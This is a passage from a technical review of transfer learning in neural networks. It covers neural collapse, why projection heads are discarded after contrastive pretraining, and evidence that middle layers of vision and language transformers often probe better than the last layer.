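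As Galanti and colleagues raised the number of training classes from 5 to 60, the training classes became less tight, the new classes became tighter, and few-shot accuracy rose. Very long training did not help. When they replaced networks from epochs 90 to 100 with the best one from the first 60 epochs, chosen by its accuracy on test images from the training classes, five-example accuracy on Mini-ImageNet rose from 72.4% to 74.7%.

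It therefore matters whose classes one measures. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, did both. They used

$$NC_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{trace}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes the variation within classes and $\Sigma_B$ the variation between class averages, with $\dagger$ marking a generalised inverse. Lower values mean tighter classes. On the new task's data, lower values went with higher linear-probe accuracy, for networks trained on labels and for CLIP across different tasks. On the original training data the relation ran the other way, and only up to a point. Looser training classes went with better transfer until $NC_1$ reached about 1 in one set of experiments, while in another the improvement continued beyond 2. Li and colleagues note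 that an untrained network has very loose classes and still transfers badly, because it doesn't separate anything.

The result for new tasks is not very surprising, because a network that already places a new task's classes in tight, distant groups has nearly solved the task. Tighter classes on the new task's training images also don't always mean higher test accuracy. Full fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 on pet breeds lowered $NC_1$ from 1.49 to 0.12, but test accuracy fell from 90.9% with a linear probe to 86.3%. On aircraft, fine-tuning lowered $NC_1$ from 19.8 to 0.25 and raised accuracy from 44.8% to 83.5%. These results fit Hui and colleagues' distinction between training and test images.

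### Loose classes in the encoder, tight ones after it

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tried to control collapse. They wanted the network to learn features that transfer, but also to detect images that belong to none of its known classes. Tight classes help with detection because an unfamiliar image is more likely to fall in the empty space between them.

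Their solution is to use different layers for the two purposes. After the encoder they place two layers with fixed weights, chosen to encourage equally spaced classes, followed by the classifier. In the encoder, they add a penalty that pushes each code away from its nearest neighbour in the batch:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i \neq n} \lVert \bar z_n - \bar z_i \rVert$$

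where $\bar z_n$ is the code of image $n$, scaled to length one. The penalty grows without limit as two codes approach each other, so complete collapse would be infinitely costly. They also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from the whole batch, with a method that treats each image separately.

Three networks were trained on ImageNet100 labels, and their frozen encoders were tested on eight other datasets. In the table, $NC_1$ is measured on the ImageNet100 classes, and the errors are averages over the eight datasets.

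| Network | $NC_1$, ordinary training | $NC_1$, new encoder | Transfer error, ordinary training | Transfer error, new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 49.5% | 41.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.11 | 1.76 | 49.4% | 47.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 2.47 | 5.77 | 52.7% | 52.6% |

The improvement was large only for VGG17, whose classes were the tightest to begin with. The small transformer's classes were already loose, and loosening them further changed almost nothing. Three networks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that looser training classes help only up to a threshold.

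The choice of normalisation complicates the result for VGG17. When Harun and colleagues kept batch normalisation but used the rest of their method, the classes were looser than the ordinary network's ($NC_1$ was 1.40), yet the transfer error was higher, at 52.0%. Replacing batch normalisation may have helped for reasons other than reducing collapse, such as making the features less dependent on the statistics of ImageNet100. In a separate comparison, training with squared error gave a transfer error 17.7 points higher than training with cross-entropy, which agrees with Kornblith and colleagues.

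The contrast between layers of the same network was clearer. In VGG17, classes were tighter in the fixed layers after the encoder, which had an $NC_1$ of 0.39. Linear probes on these layers' output had an error of 66.4% on the new datasets, compared with 41.9% for the encoder. The fixed layers were better at detecting unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of images from known classes, they wrongly accepted 65.1% of unfamiliar images, compared with 87.6% for the encoder.

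## Why the projection head is thrown away

The layers nearest the loss in a contrastive network usually transfer worse than the encoder before them, as also happens in Harun and colleagues' VGG17, so researchers delete these layers after pretraining. Bordes and colleagues named this practice Guillotine Regularization and find it "a little vexing", because the deleted output is the one that training explicitly made invariant.

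### Where the loss acts

Take two views of a slim, smooth-coated cat, one tinted ginger and the other grey. Suppose the encoder records shape, texture and colour as +1 or −1, so that the views get the codes (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). Their cosine similarity is 1/3. Now add a linear head that copies shape and texture and drops colour:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both views leave the head as (1, 1), with a similarity of 1. To adjust the encoder, training passes the gradient of the loss back through the head:

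$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = W^\top \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = (g_1, g_2, 0)$$

Here $z$ is the encoder's output, $h$ is the head's output, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients for shape and texture. The gradient's entry for colour is zero whatever the loss, so training neither rewards nor penalises the encoder for recording colour. Without the head, the loss would act on the similarity of 1/3 and push the encoder to discard colour.

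The loss requires invariance only at the head's output, so the encoder may or may not be invariant. For example, an encoder that drops colour, followed by a head that copies everything it receives, would satisfy the loss as well as an encoder that keeps colour, followed by a head that drops it.

### The best layer to keep

Bordes and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a three-layer head and fitted a linear probe at every layer. With self-supervised losses, probes were up to 30 percentage points more accurate on the encoder's output than on the head's. Every head layer had 2048 outputs, so the gap was not caused by a smaller code, as it could be with SimCLR's usual head, which shrinks the code from 2048 numbers to 128. With Barlow Twins, the gap was small at first and widened after about ten passes through the data. Vision transformers had gaps of up to 20 points.

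They also rendered three-dimensional objects under a spotlight, varying the object's rotation, the colour of the floor, and the colour and position of the light. They trained one network to predict the rotation from labels and another with SimCLR. The table shows where linear probes did best in this test and in networks trained on ImageNet. CLEVR contains rendered scenes of simple objects, and Places205 contains photographs of 205 kinds of scene.

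| Training | Probe's task | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation labels | Object's rotation | Last layer |
| Rotation labels | Position of the light | Three to five layers before the last |
| SimCLR on rendered objects | Object's rotation | Fourth and last block of the encoder |
| SimCLR on rendered objects | Colour of the light | Third block of the encoder |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | ImageNet, all labels | Encoder's output |
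| SimCLR on ImageNet | ImageNet with 1% of labels, EuroSAT, CLEVR | First layer of the head |
| ImageNet labels, with a head | ImageNet | Last layer of the head |
| ImageNet labels, with a head | Places205, CLEVR | Second layer of the head |

Discarding the whole head is therefore only a rule of thumb. For the network trained on ImageNet labels, it was the worst choice on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. The error score was 63.3 at the encoder's output, 58.0 after the first head layer and 59.0 after the last. (Layers inside the encoder can also beat its output, as the rendered objects show.)

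Accuracy at the head's output is also a poor guide to accuracy at the encoder. When Bordes and colleagues varied settings such as SimCLR's temperature or the learning rate, accuracy changed a great deal at the head's output but barely at the encoder.

### Changing which images count as a match

If the head's output is poor because the pretraining task differs from the downstream task, bringing the two tasks closer should shrink the gap. Bordes and colleagues tested this by training three SimCLR networks on ImageNet that differed only in their positive pairs. The first used the ordinary pairs, two altered copies of the same photograph. The second paired each photograph with its nearest neighbour according to a pretrained network, and the third paired photographs of the same class.

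With nearest-neighbour pairs, the encoder's advantage shrank considerably on several downstream tasks. With class pairs, the head's output was much more accurate than the encoder's on ImageNet, whether the probe had all the labels, 10% of them or 1%. A worse encoder cannot by itself explain this reversal, because the head's output was also far more accurate than the head's output in ordinary SimCLR.

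This is the best evidence that layers near the loss are bad only for tasks that don't match the loss. The result for nearest neighbours is harder to interpret, because choosing the pairs also brings in what the earlier network learned.

The researchers also generated images from the codes at each layer, using a photograph of a golden retriever. With ordinary pairs, the last layers of the head lost the breed, but with class pairs the breed stayed the same at every layer.

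Cropping or tinting a photograph does not change a dog's breed, so a network can be invariant to both and still keep information about breed. Invariance to colour could remove some of that information, because colour helps to identify a golden retriever. But the 30-point gap on ImageNet probably has another cause as well, such as the head giving little weight to features that distinguish classes.

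### The geometry of an invariant head

Chaudhry describes the head as changing how distances are measured. As the tint of a photograph changes gradually, the encoder's output traces a path. Let $v$ be the direction of that path at some point, and let $J_h$ be the matrix of the head's derivatives there. If the head's output does not change at all with the tint, then

$$J_h v = 0 \quad\text{and so}\quad v^\top J_h^\top J_h v = 0$$

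The second expression is the squared length that the head gives to a small step along $v$. An exactly invariant head therefore gives zero length to small steps in every direction in which augmentation moves the encoder's code. In the cat example, $v = (0, 0, 1)$ and $Wv = 0$. A linear head has to remove the same directions at every code, while a nonlinear head can remove different directions at different codes.

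Chaudhry trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, including rotation among the augmentations, and compared the two outputs. The spread in the table is the average squared distance between the codes of an image's rotated copies and their centre, after scaling all codes to length one. The probes predict the rotation angle, not the object in the image.

| Measure | Encoder | Head |
|---|---|---|
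| Spread under rotation | 0.0225 | 0.0010 |
| Distance between class averages | 0.432 | 0.111 |
| Angle, linear probe | 52.3% | 37.6% |
| Angle, small nonlinear probe | 55.5% | 43.6% |

The head reduced the spread about 22-fold and made the angle harder to predict. A nonlinear probe recovered some of what the linear probe missed, but its accuracy was still 11.9 points lower at the head than at the encoder.

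Most of the 22-fold compression was a general shrinking of the codes. The distance between class averages also shrank, by a factor of 3.9, or about 15 when squared for comparison with the spread. Relative to that squared distance, the spread fell only about 1.4-fold.

The spread can be a poor measure of information. In a small vision transformer, the projection head reduced the spread about 4000-fold, but linear-probe accuracy for the angle fell only from 40.8% to 34.9%.

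### Is discarding the head a theoretical necessity?

Chaudhry concludes that discarding the head is "a theoretical necessity" for recovering the information it filters out. The argument uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely one could infer the augmentation settings from a slightly noisy code. The rank of the information matrix $\mathcal{I}$ counts the independent settings that one could infer at all. The theorem is

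$$\mathrm{rank}\left(\mathcal{I}_{\text{head}}\right) \le \mathrm{rank}\left(\mathcal{I}_{\text{encoder}}\right) - \dim \mathcal{V}$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ contains all the directions in which small augmentations move the encoder's code.

The theorem compares the head with the encoder but does not measure how much the encoder has kept. The dimension of $\mathcal{V}$ already equals the rank for the encoder, so the inequality shows only that an exactly invariant head retains nothing about the settings. If the encoder had itself become invariant, $\mathcal{V}$ would have dimension zero, the inequality would reduce to 0 ≤ 0, and discarding the head would recover nothing.

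Chaudhry's proof excludes this case by assuming that the encoder is not already invariant. Chaudhry justifies the assumption by the encoder's random initialisation and high capacity. But the encoder is random only before training, and training might make it invariant.

The theorem also requires exact invariance. If the head's output changes even slightly with a setting, that setting counts towards the rank in full. A linear probe on the CIFAR-10 head's output predicted the angle correctly more than a third of the time, so that head was not exactly invariant.

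Some publicly released networks depart further from the assumption. Chaudhry gradually changed the hue of photographs and measured the cosine similarity between their codes and those of the originals. In a vision transformer trained with DINO, a method in which one network learns to match another's output, the head raised the average similarity by 0.23. In ResNet-50s trained with VICReg and Barlow Twins, the heads lowered it by about 0.4. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because a ResNet-50's encoder outputs are never negative, which tends to raise the similarity between any two of them.

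Chaudhry interprets both results to mean that the head protects the encoder from having to produce invariant features in DINO and uncorrelated features in the other two. Because this explanation fits both compression and expansion, it does little to predict what a new method's head will do. Discarding the head is also not necessary for every task, since keeping it worked better on ImageNet when positive pairs came from the same class.

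### Unequal weights from layer to layer

Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, explain the gap without assuming exact invariance. They start with a linear encoder and a linear head of the same width. If the two layers are balanced when training begins, they stay balanced, and each contributes equally to the weight the whole network gives a feature. A feature with a total weight of 0.20 therefore has a weight of $\sqrt{0.20}$, or about 0.45, at the encoder's output.

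If features have size one and no noise is added, the total weight is one minus the probability that an augmentation redraws the feature. The weights below use the probabilities from the earlier cat example.

| Feature | Chance of being redrawn | Weight at the encoder's output | Weight at the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Texture | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Colour | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

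To estimate how many labels a classifier needs, Xue and colleagues add up the squared weights and divide by the squared weight of the feature that determines the label. This assumes that the features are equally large in the downstream data. For colour, the result is 9.3 at the encoder and 35.8 at the head, so the encoder is much better. For shape, it is 1.9 at the encoder and 1.6 at the head, so the head is slightly better. So the model predicts that the best layer depends on the task, as it did for Bordes and colleagues.

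It also predicts that very strong features get small weights, because a large feature needs little amplification. Xue and colleagues tested this by blending handwritten digits into CIFAR-10 photographs, training with SimCLR, and then training probes to classify plain digit images. As the digits became more visible during SimCLR training, accuracy at the head's output rose and then fell, while accuracy at the encoder hardly changed. When they removed the digit from one view more often, the encoder's advantage over the head grew.

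In the linear model, the encoder also lacks any feature that the head drops entirely, but a nonlinear head can block a feature that the encoder partly keeps. Xue and colleagues analyse units that output zero until their input exceeds a threshold. If augmentation always randomises a feature, training lowers its weight and raises the threshold until the head blocks it completely. The gradient then vanishes, as it did for colour in the cat example, so the encoder keeps what remains of the feature.

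Weight decay steadily shrinks weights that the loss does not maintain, so it can remove this remainder. The analysis predicts that the encoder will eventually lose the feature. In the digit experiment, strong weight decay eliminated the encoder's advantage and could reverse it. Whether the encoder retains information therefore depends on how it is trained and cannot be deduced from a theorem about an invariant head.

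### A fixed head and heads for labelled data

If unequal weighting explains the benefit, a head that only reweights features should work without training. Xue and colleagues built such a head, which divides each successive component of the code by a further factor of $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1.05$, the hundredth component shrinks about 125-fold before it reaches the loss. The table compares encoders trained with no head, an ordinary trained head and the fixed head. UrbanCars tests whether city cars can be told from country cars, with few labelled examples, when their usual backgrounds are swapped.

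| Training | Test | No head | Trained head | Fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, digits on photographs | Digits | 77.0% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Supervised contrastive, 20 broad CIFAR-100 classes | 100 finer classes | 21.8% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Ordinary supervised, 20 broad CIFAR-100 classes | 100 finer classes | 31.4% | 33.7% | 32.2% |
| Ordinary supervised, UrbanCars | Swapped backgrounds | 82.2% | 86.1% | 87.0% |

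Xue and colleagues conclude that reweighting accounts for all or most of the benefit, which fits the tests on digits and cars. But on the finer CIFAR-100 classes, the fixed head gave only about 60% of the trained head's gain with supervised contrastive learning, and a third with ordinary supervised training.

The CIFAR-100 results also help explain why supervised contrastive learning transferred better than cross-entropy in the earlier comparison of losses. On CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive learning beat ordinary supervised training when both had a head, but lost by almost ten points when neither did. With the supervised contrastive loss, probes for the finer classes were 36.0% accurate before the head and 25.7% after it, which means that much of the class tightening took place in the head.

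Bordes and colleagues found a similar division in a network trained with a head on 250 ImageNet classes. The head's output was best for those classes, but for other sets of 250 classes the best layer was at or just after the encoder's output. They also cite Yizhou Wang and colleagues (2022) and Sarıyıldız and colleagues (2023), who found that adding a head to supervised training was highly beneficial.

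A projection head can help even when it is added late. Xue and colleagues attached one to a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued training for 50 epochs. At the same accuracy on ordinary images, the features before the head gave better accuracy on unusual images than features from continued training without a head.

### The head as an information filter

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, argue that a good head removes information irrelevant to the contrastive loss and passes on the rest. Let $Z_1$ be the encoder's output, $Z_2$ the head's output, $R$ the target of the contrastive task and $Y$ the downstream label. They prove that

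$$I(Y;Z_1) \ge I(R;Y) - \big(I(Z_1;Z_2) - I(Z_1;R)\big)$$

The inequality guarantees the encoder at most $I(R;Y)$ of information about the label, although the bound seems to improve as the head shares less information with the encoder. The head's output must carry all the information that links the encoder to $R$, so $I(Z_1;R)$ can never exceed $I(Z_1;Z_2)$, and the right-hand side is at most $I(R;Y)$. The encoder is already guaranteed that much because processing cannot add information about the label, so a more selective head cannot raise the guarantee.

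In the example with three independent bits, suppose the head outputs shape and texture, the loss depends on both, and the task is to predict colour. The right-hand side is then 0 − (2 − 2) = 0 bits, whether the encoder's output determines the colour exactly or contains no information about it.

Ouyang and colleagues also prove an upper bound, which does distinguish these cases:

$$I(Y;Z_1) \le I(Y;Z_2) + H(Z_1) - I(Z_1;Z_2)$$

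If the encoder has kept colour, the bound allows 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 bit of information about it, and otherwise 0 + 2 − 2 = 0 bits. A selective head therefore leaves room for extra information in the encoder, but the bound doesn't guarantee that training will add any.

The experiments support the idea better than the lower bound does. Ouyang and colleagues compared 16 SimCLR runs on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including a run with no head. They varied the head's width and depth and some training settings. Estimates of both bounds correlated strongly with the encoder's accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues then made heads more selective in three ways: penalizing the estimated information shared by the head and encoder, rounding the head's outputs, and keeping only the most active of many hidden units (a sparse head). The results on CIFAR-100 with SimCLR were as follows.

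| Head | Estimated shared information | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 58.1% |
| Weak penalty | 1.28 | 59.4% |
| Rounded outputs | 1.16 | 60.2% |
| Sparse | 1.02 | 62.0% |
| Strong penalty | 0.36 | 50.7% |

Moderate filtering helped, but the head that shared the least information gave the worst encoder. Ouyang and colleagues argue that this happened because the strong penalty also removed information needed for the contrastive task.

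The sparse head had 100,000 hidden units instead of the usual 2048, but sparsity itself affected accuracy. When the researchers varied only the number of active units, accuracy peaked at an intermediate number. On ImageNet100, the sparse head's gains were smaller, at 1.1 points with SimCLR and 1.9 with Barlow Twins. These probes all used classes from the pretraining dataset, so the results don't show whether more selective heads improve transfer.

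### Codes that use too few dimensions

Another explanation is that the head protects the encoder from dimensional collapse, in which codes vary in far fewer dimensions than they have. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2022) propose this in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*.

Bordes and colleagues report that, with the head removed, applying the loss to only one part of the encoder's output worked considerably better than applying it to the whole output. They attribute this mostly to the ResNet's residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. The parts of the output that the loss isn't applied to can therefore carry information from earlier layers, which the loss still trains.

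This experiment suggests that a network can do without a projection head if part of its output is left out of the loss. It doesn't explain why the best layer varies by task, and Xue and colleagues criticise the account for not addressing mismatches between pretraining and downstream tasks.

### Depth, width and training without a head

The explanations overlap, but they suggest different ways to design a head. The last row follows from the experiment with the divided output.

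| Explanation | Deeper head | Wider head |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric compression | The head can compress more, and the encoder can keep more | With a linear head and weight decay, the encoder can keep more dimensions |
| Unequal weights | The encoder weights features more equally | The linear model keeps more features, with the same weights |
| Information filter | Helps only if the head still passes on what the loss needs | Helps only if the head still filters enough |
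| Dimensional collapse | Depth is not essential | A larger part of the output is exposed to the loss |

In the linear model of Xue and colleagues, colour's total weight of 0.20 is the product of equal weights in each layer. Adding a second layer to the head makes it a product of three weights instead of two, so colour's weight at the encoder's output rises from 0.45 to 0.58. Chaudhry varied the head's depth in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

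| Head | Linear probe at the encoder | Linear probe at the head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| Two layers | 73.4% | 56.5% |
| Three layers | 75.2% | 51.1% |

With deeper heads, the encoders were better but the heads' own outputs were worse. This result is consistent with both the geometric account and unequal weighting, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It could also fit the information-filter account if the deeper heads filtered out more information.

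The evidence on width is less consistent. Chaudhry argues that with a linear head, weight decay eventually removes every encoder dimension that the head ignores, leaving no more dimensions than the head has outputs. But in experiments by Bordes, Lavoie and colleagues, narrowing a linear head either helped slightly or made no consistent difference. The argument applies to the limit of endless training, and real training may stop long before that.

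The head was still standard in 2026, when Chaudhry suggested developing a loss that needs no head as a direction for future work. A separately trained head is not essential, since applying the loss to only part of the output or using a fixed reweighting also gives the encoder some protection from the loss. Bordes and colleagues would prefer to make this protection unnecessary by choosing training pairs that match the downstream task, but this requires knowing something about the task before pretraining.

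## Why middle layers can transfer better than the last

Discarding the projection head removes the layers closest to the loss, but the encoder's last layers were trained with the same loss and may have specialised too. Blumer, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions*, tested this with networks trained on labels. They trained one network for each of 93 variables, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, on the same retinal photographs from 68,000 patients, so only the task differed. They then fitted linear probes at 19 layers of every network to predict all 93 variables, about 164,000 probes in total.

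Accuracy usually rose up to the middle layers and then fell, but it levelled off or kept rising when the probe's task was the one the network had been trained on. The last layers were therefore worse mainly for other tasks, as expected if those layers specialise in the training task. However, networks trained to predict sex or blood testosterone predicted height better than the network trained on height itself.

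### Eight places to read in every block

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. A series of blocks then updates these lists, one block after another. In each block, an attention step brings in information from other patches, and then a feedforward network processes each patch separately. Both steps add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Researchers usually probe the residual stream after the last block.

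*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) used more than 144,000 linear probes to compare this baseline with the alternatives. The study probed eight outputs in every block: two normalisation steps, the attention step, the two linear layers of the feedforward network, the activation function between them, and the residual stream after each addition. It covered 15 vision models on 18 datasets and nine language models on 24 text classification tasks.

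The vision models come from four families. ViT trains on class labels, DINOv2 and DINOv3 train one network to match another's output across different crops, and AIMv2 predicts image patches and text in sequence. For each image, the researchers averaged an output over all the patches before fitting the probe. The gain from choosing the best location is

$$G_{\text{joint}} = \max_{\ell,\,m}\, \mathrm{acc}(\ell, m) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{last block}, \text{residual stream})$$

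where $\ell$ is the block and $m$ is one of the eight outputs. The table gives average results over the 18 datasets for the one model size that all four families share, about 307 million weights. Pretraining scale is the number of image patches (and similar tokens) that a model processed during pretraining.

| Family | Pretraining scale | Baseline accuracy | Gain from last block's activation | Gain from best location |
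|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.25 trillion | 66.0% | 2.3 points | 4.4 points |
| DINOv2 | 1.75 trillion | 78.0% | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| AIMv2 | 3.15 trillion | 79.4% | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |
| DINOv3 | 3.90 trillion | 79.8% | 0.4 points | 1.7 points |

Across the four DINOv3 sizes, the best location gained only 1.1 to 1.7 points on average.

Most of the gain in vision came from reading a different part of the block rather than an earlier block. The best location was the output of an activation function in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best block but still reading from the residual stream recovered an average of 31.9% of the gain from choosing both the block and the location within it.

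Odonnat and colleagues therefore suggest always reading the activation in the last block, which beat the baseline in 63.7% of combinations. They report that this rule recovers 41.9% of the joint gain on average, but it lowered the average accuracy of the smallest ViT by 6.6 points and also lowered the average for three of the four DINOv3 sizes. Averaged over all 15 models, the rule raised accuracy by only about 0.3 points, compared with 2.2 for the best location.

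### Why the best location is an upper bound

The researchers chose the best location by comparing accuracies on the test data, so some of the gain may be luck. The gain also can't be negative, because the baseline is one of the candidates. A model with 24 blocks has 192 locations. Suppose all of them had a true accuracy of 90%, and the test set had 2000 images, as three of the 18 test sets do. Each measured accuracy would typically be off by about 0.7 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 192 would overstate the true accuracy by about 1.8 points on average. The real bias is smaller, because probes tested on the same images tend to make similar errors.

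The largest gains are too large to be due to luck. On Quickdraw, a collection of simple drawings with 34,500 test images, using the best location raised the accuracy of the DINOv2 model with 307 million weights from 59.6% to 68.0%. In practice, a user would have to choose the location with separate validation data and would usually gain somewhat less than reported.

### Difficult tasks and corrupted images

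Odonnat and colleagues define a dataset's transfer difficulty as the baseline probe's average error across the 15 models. Across the 18 datasets, the gain from the best location rose with difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.87. They conclude that the choice of location matters more when the new data differ more from the pretraining data.

Some of this correlation arises because both quantities depend on the same baseline accuracy. If the baseline is 99.7% accurate on a dataset, the gain can be at most 0.3 points. The pattern can also look quite different when the gain is measured as a share of the baseline's errors. For the same DINOv2 model, the best location removed 38% of the errors on satellite photographs, where the baseline was already 97.4% accurate. It removed 21% on Quickdraw and only 6% on RxRx1, a set of cell images on which the baseline was 4.8% accurate.

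Their experiment with corrupted images is more informative. They trained probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on copies with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. With more severe corruption, the gain rose and the best location moved to earlier blocks. Extra room for improvement could explain the larger gains, but not this shift.

They also probed a ViT before and after fine-tuning it on each of four datasets. Before fine-tuning, middle layers did best on the data that differed most from the pretraining images. Afterwards, accuracy rose with depth up to the last layers. Like the retinal experiment, this suggests that the last layers become best for whatever task the network trains on.

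Families with more pretraining gained less from changing the location, as the table shows. The best location removed 15.7% of the baseline's errors for ViT but 7.6% for DINOv3. This may be because longer pretraining exposes a network to more images like those in later tasks. But Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of scale, because the four families also differ in their training losses, data and design. Model size had no significant effect within a family.

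### Language models

The advantage of middle layers is clearer in language models. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks that involve classifying, grouping or ranking texts. On nearly every task, at least one earlier layer beat the last, with average improvements of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Skean and colleagues attribute much of the middle layers' advantage to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each word from the words before it. They measured how varied a model's representations are within a single text. This variety dropped sharply in the middle layers of autoregressive models but was much steadier across the layers of BERT, which sees the words on both sides of a gap. However, middle layers also outperformed the last one in BERT, so autoregressive training cannot be the whole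 explanation.

Odonnat and colleagues found smaller but consistent gains in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The best location for each model raised its average accuracy by 2.0 to 4.1 points. Unlike in vision, choosing the block usually mattered more than choosing the output within the last block.

The choices of depth and output worked best together. Reading the residual stream 60% of the way through the network gained about 0.5 points on average, while reading the second normalisation step at the same depth gained 2.4. Normalisation may help by rescaling each word's representation before the probe averages them, so that a few very large ones do not dominate. The researchers chose both the depth and the output after seeing results on the same tasks, so these gains may also be somewhat overestimated.

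### Contrastive image-text training

None of the models that Odonnat and colleagues tested was trained mainly with a contrastive loss. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on encoders trained that way. They trained a 50-layer transformer with 1.9 billion weights to match images and videos with their captions, then tested its frozen layers on tasks very different from caption matching, such as following an object through a video, labelling every pixel and estimating depth.

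The table compares the last layer with the best-performing layer. Higher scores are better for tracking and pixel labelling, and lower errors are better for depth.

| Encoder | Tracking, last → best | Pixel labelling, last → best | Depth error, last → best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 37.1 → 39.4 | 38.3 → 39.4 | 0.397 → 0.366 |
| Perception Encoder | 42.8 → 56.8 | 38.6 → 41.5 | 0.309 → 0.249 |
| AIMv2-3B | 29.3 → 54.7 | 31.9 → 41.6 | 0.326 → 0.311 |
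| DINOv2-g | 58.5 → 58.5 | 48.4 → 48.7 | 0.290 → 0.279 |

Perception Encoder's best layer for tracking was layer 32. Up to that layer, each patch attended mostly to nearby patches. From layer 33 onwards, every patch also attended to a few background patches, which had started collecting information about the whole image. Bolya and colleagues describe the later layers as a decoder that builds the summary needed for matching captions. Tracking depends on matching small regions from frame to frame, so it gets worse as soon as this process begins. The best layer for depth was layer 39, so some of the collected information is useful for other tasks.

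Bolya and colleagues also used a smaller encoder to test how each change to their training method affected object detection. Together, the changes raised the best layer's score by almost 10 points over ordinary CLIP training, but the last layer hardly improved after the first change, which was to raise the image resolution in stages. Doubling the batch size and switching to a different optimiser with a higher learning rate improved ImageNet classification, but neither improved detection at the best layer. They suggest that fitting the contrastive loss more closely may stop improving general features after a certain point.

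### Moving the features to the output

Bolya and colleagues trained the network further to make its useful features available at the end. For language tasks, they removed the last three layers, connected layer 47 to a language model, and trained both models to describe images and answer questions about them. They then detached the language model and kept the encoder.

Their preliminary tests show why they removed those layers. Attaching the language model to layer 47 instead of layer 50 raised the average score on questions about documents and charts from 56.6 to 65.9, and slightly lowered the captioning score, from 116.7 to 115.7. Captioning is closer to the original training task, so these results are consistent with the last layers being specialised for that task. After the full training, the last layer of the new encoder was the best in every category tested. It also improved at locating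 objects from descriptions, although the training data contained no examples of that task.

For spatial tasks, they trained the last layer to reproduce the encoder's original layer 41 features while hiding 75% of the image patches. This worked well for detection, depth and pixel labelling but less well for tracking, so they added a second target based on SAM 2.1, a network that outlines objects. For each of 1024 points in an image, SAM predicts which pixels belong to the same object as that point. These predictions imply how similar the patches should be to each other, and the encoder learned to reproduce those similarities.

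Alignment with both targets raised the last layer's tracking score from 42.8 to 61.5 and its pixel-labelling score from 38.6 to 48.9, and reduced its depth error from 0.309 to 0.275. The new tracking score is higher than that of the original encoder's best layer, probably because SAM supplied additional information. For depth, however, layer 39 of the original encoder was still better than any layer of the new one, so alignment did not preserve everything that had been available in the original encoder.

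### Conflicting results for DINO encoders

Skean and colleagues tested five vision transformers on ImageNet. In four of them, including DINOv2, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. Only AIM, an autoregressive predecessor of AIMv2, was most accurate in its middle layers. They concluded that middle layers have an advantage in vision only after autoregressive training. But Odonnat and colleagues found gains from using earlier layers in DINOv2 and even in DINOv3, whose developers had reported that classification improves smoothly towards the last layers.

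The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. Skean and colleagues tested vision models only on ImageNet, and DINO encoders are good at recognising objects in ordinary photographs. Odonnat and colleagues used 18 other datasets and found almost no gain on the easier photographic ones. Using the best location improved the 307-million-weight DINOv3 model by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 but by 7.0 on Quickdraw. Bolya and colleagues found that DINOv2's last layers were the best or close to it for tracking and pixel labelling. For reading text in images, DINOv2's accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then dropped sharply.

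Skean and colleagues compared whole blocks. Odonnat and colleagues also compared outputs within blocks, so their joint gain can be large even when the last block is best. They also averaged over image patches and left out the token that ViT and DINO models use to summarise an image. The pretraining loss acts directly on that token, so a baseline that included it might have been stronger. This could matter most for ViT, whose classifier uses only that token.

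### Compression in the tunnel

Specialisation describes which tasks do worse with features from the last layers. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) proposes a mechanism by which these layers become less useful in networks trained on labels. The early layers make the classes linearly separable, and the remaining layers, which the paper calls the tunnel, mostly compress the result.

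The researchers define the start of the tunnel as the first layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. In a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, this was layer 7. Inside the tunnel, the number of directions in which the features varied appreciably fell to about ten, the number of classes. The researchers then fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had not been trained on. In most experiments, the probe on the last layer before the tunnel was the most accurate, and accuracy fell along with the number of directions.

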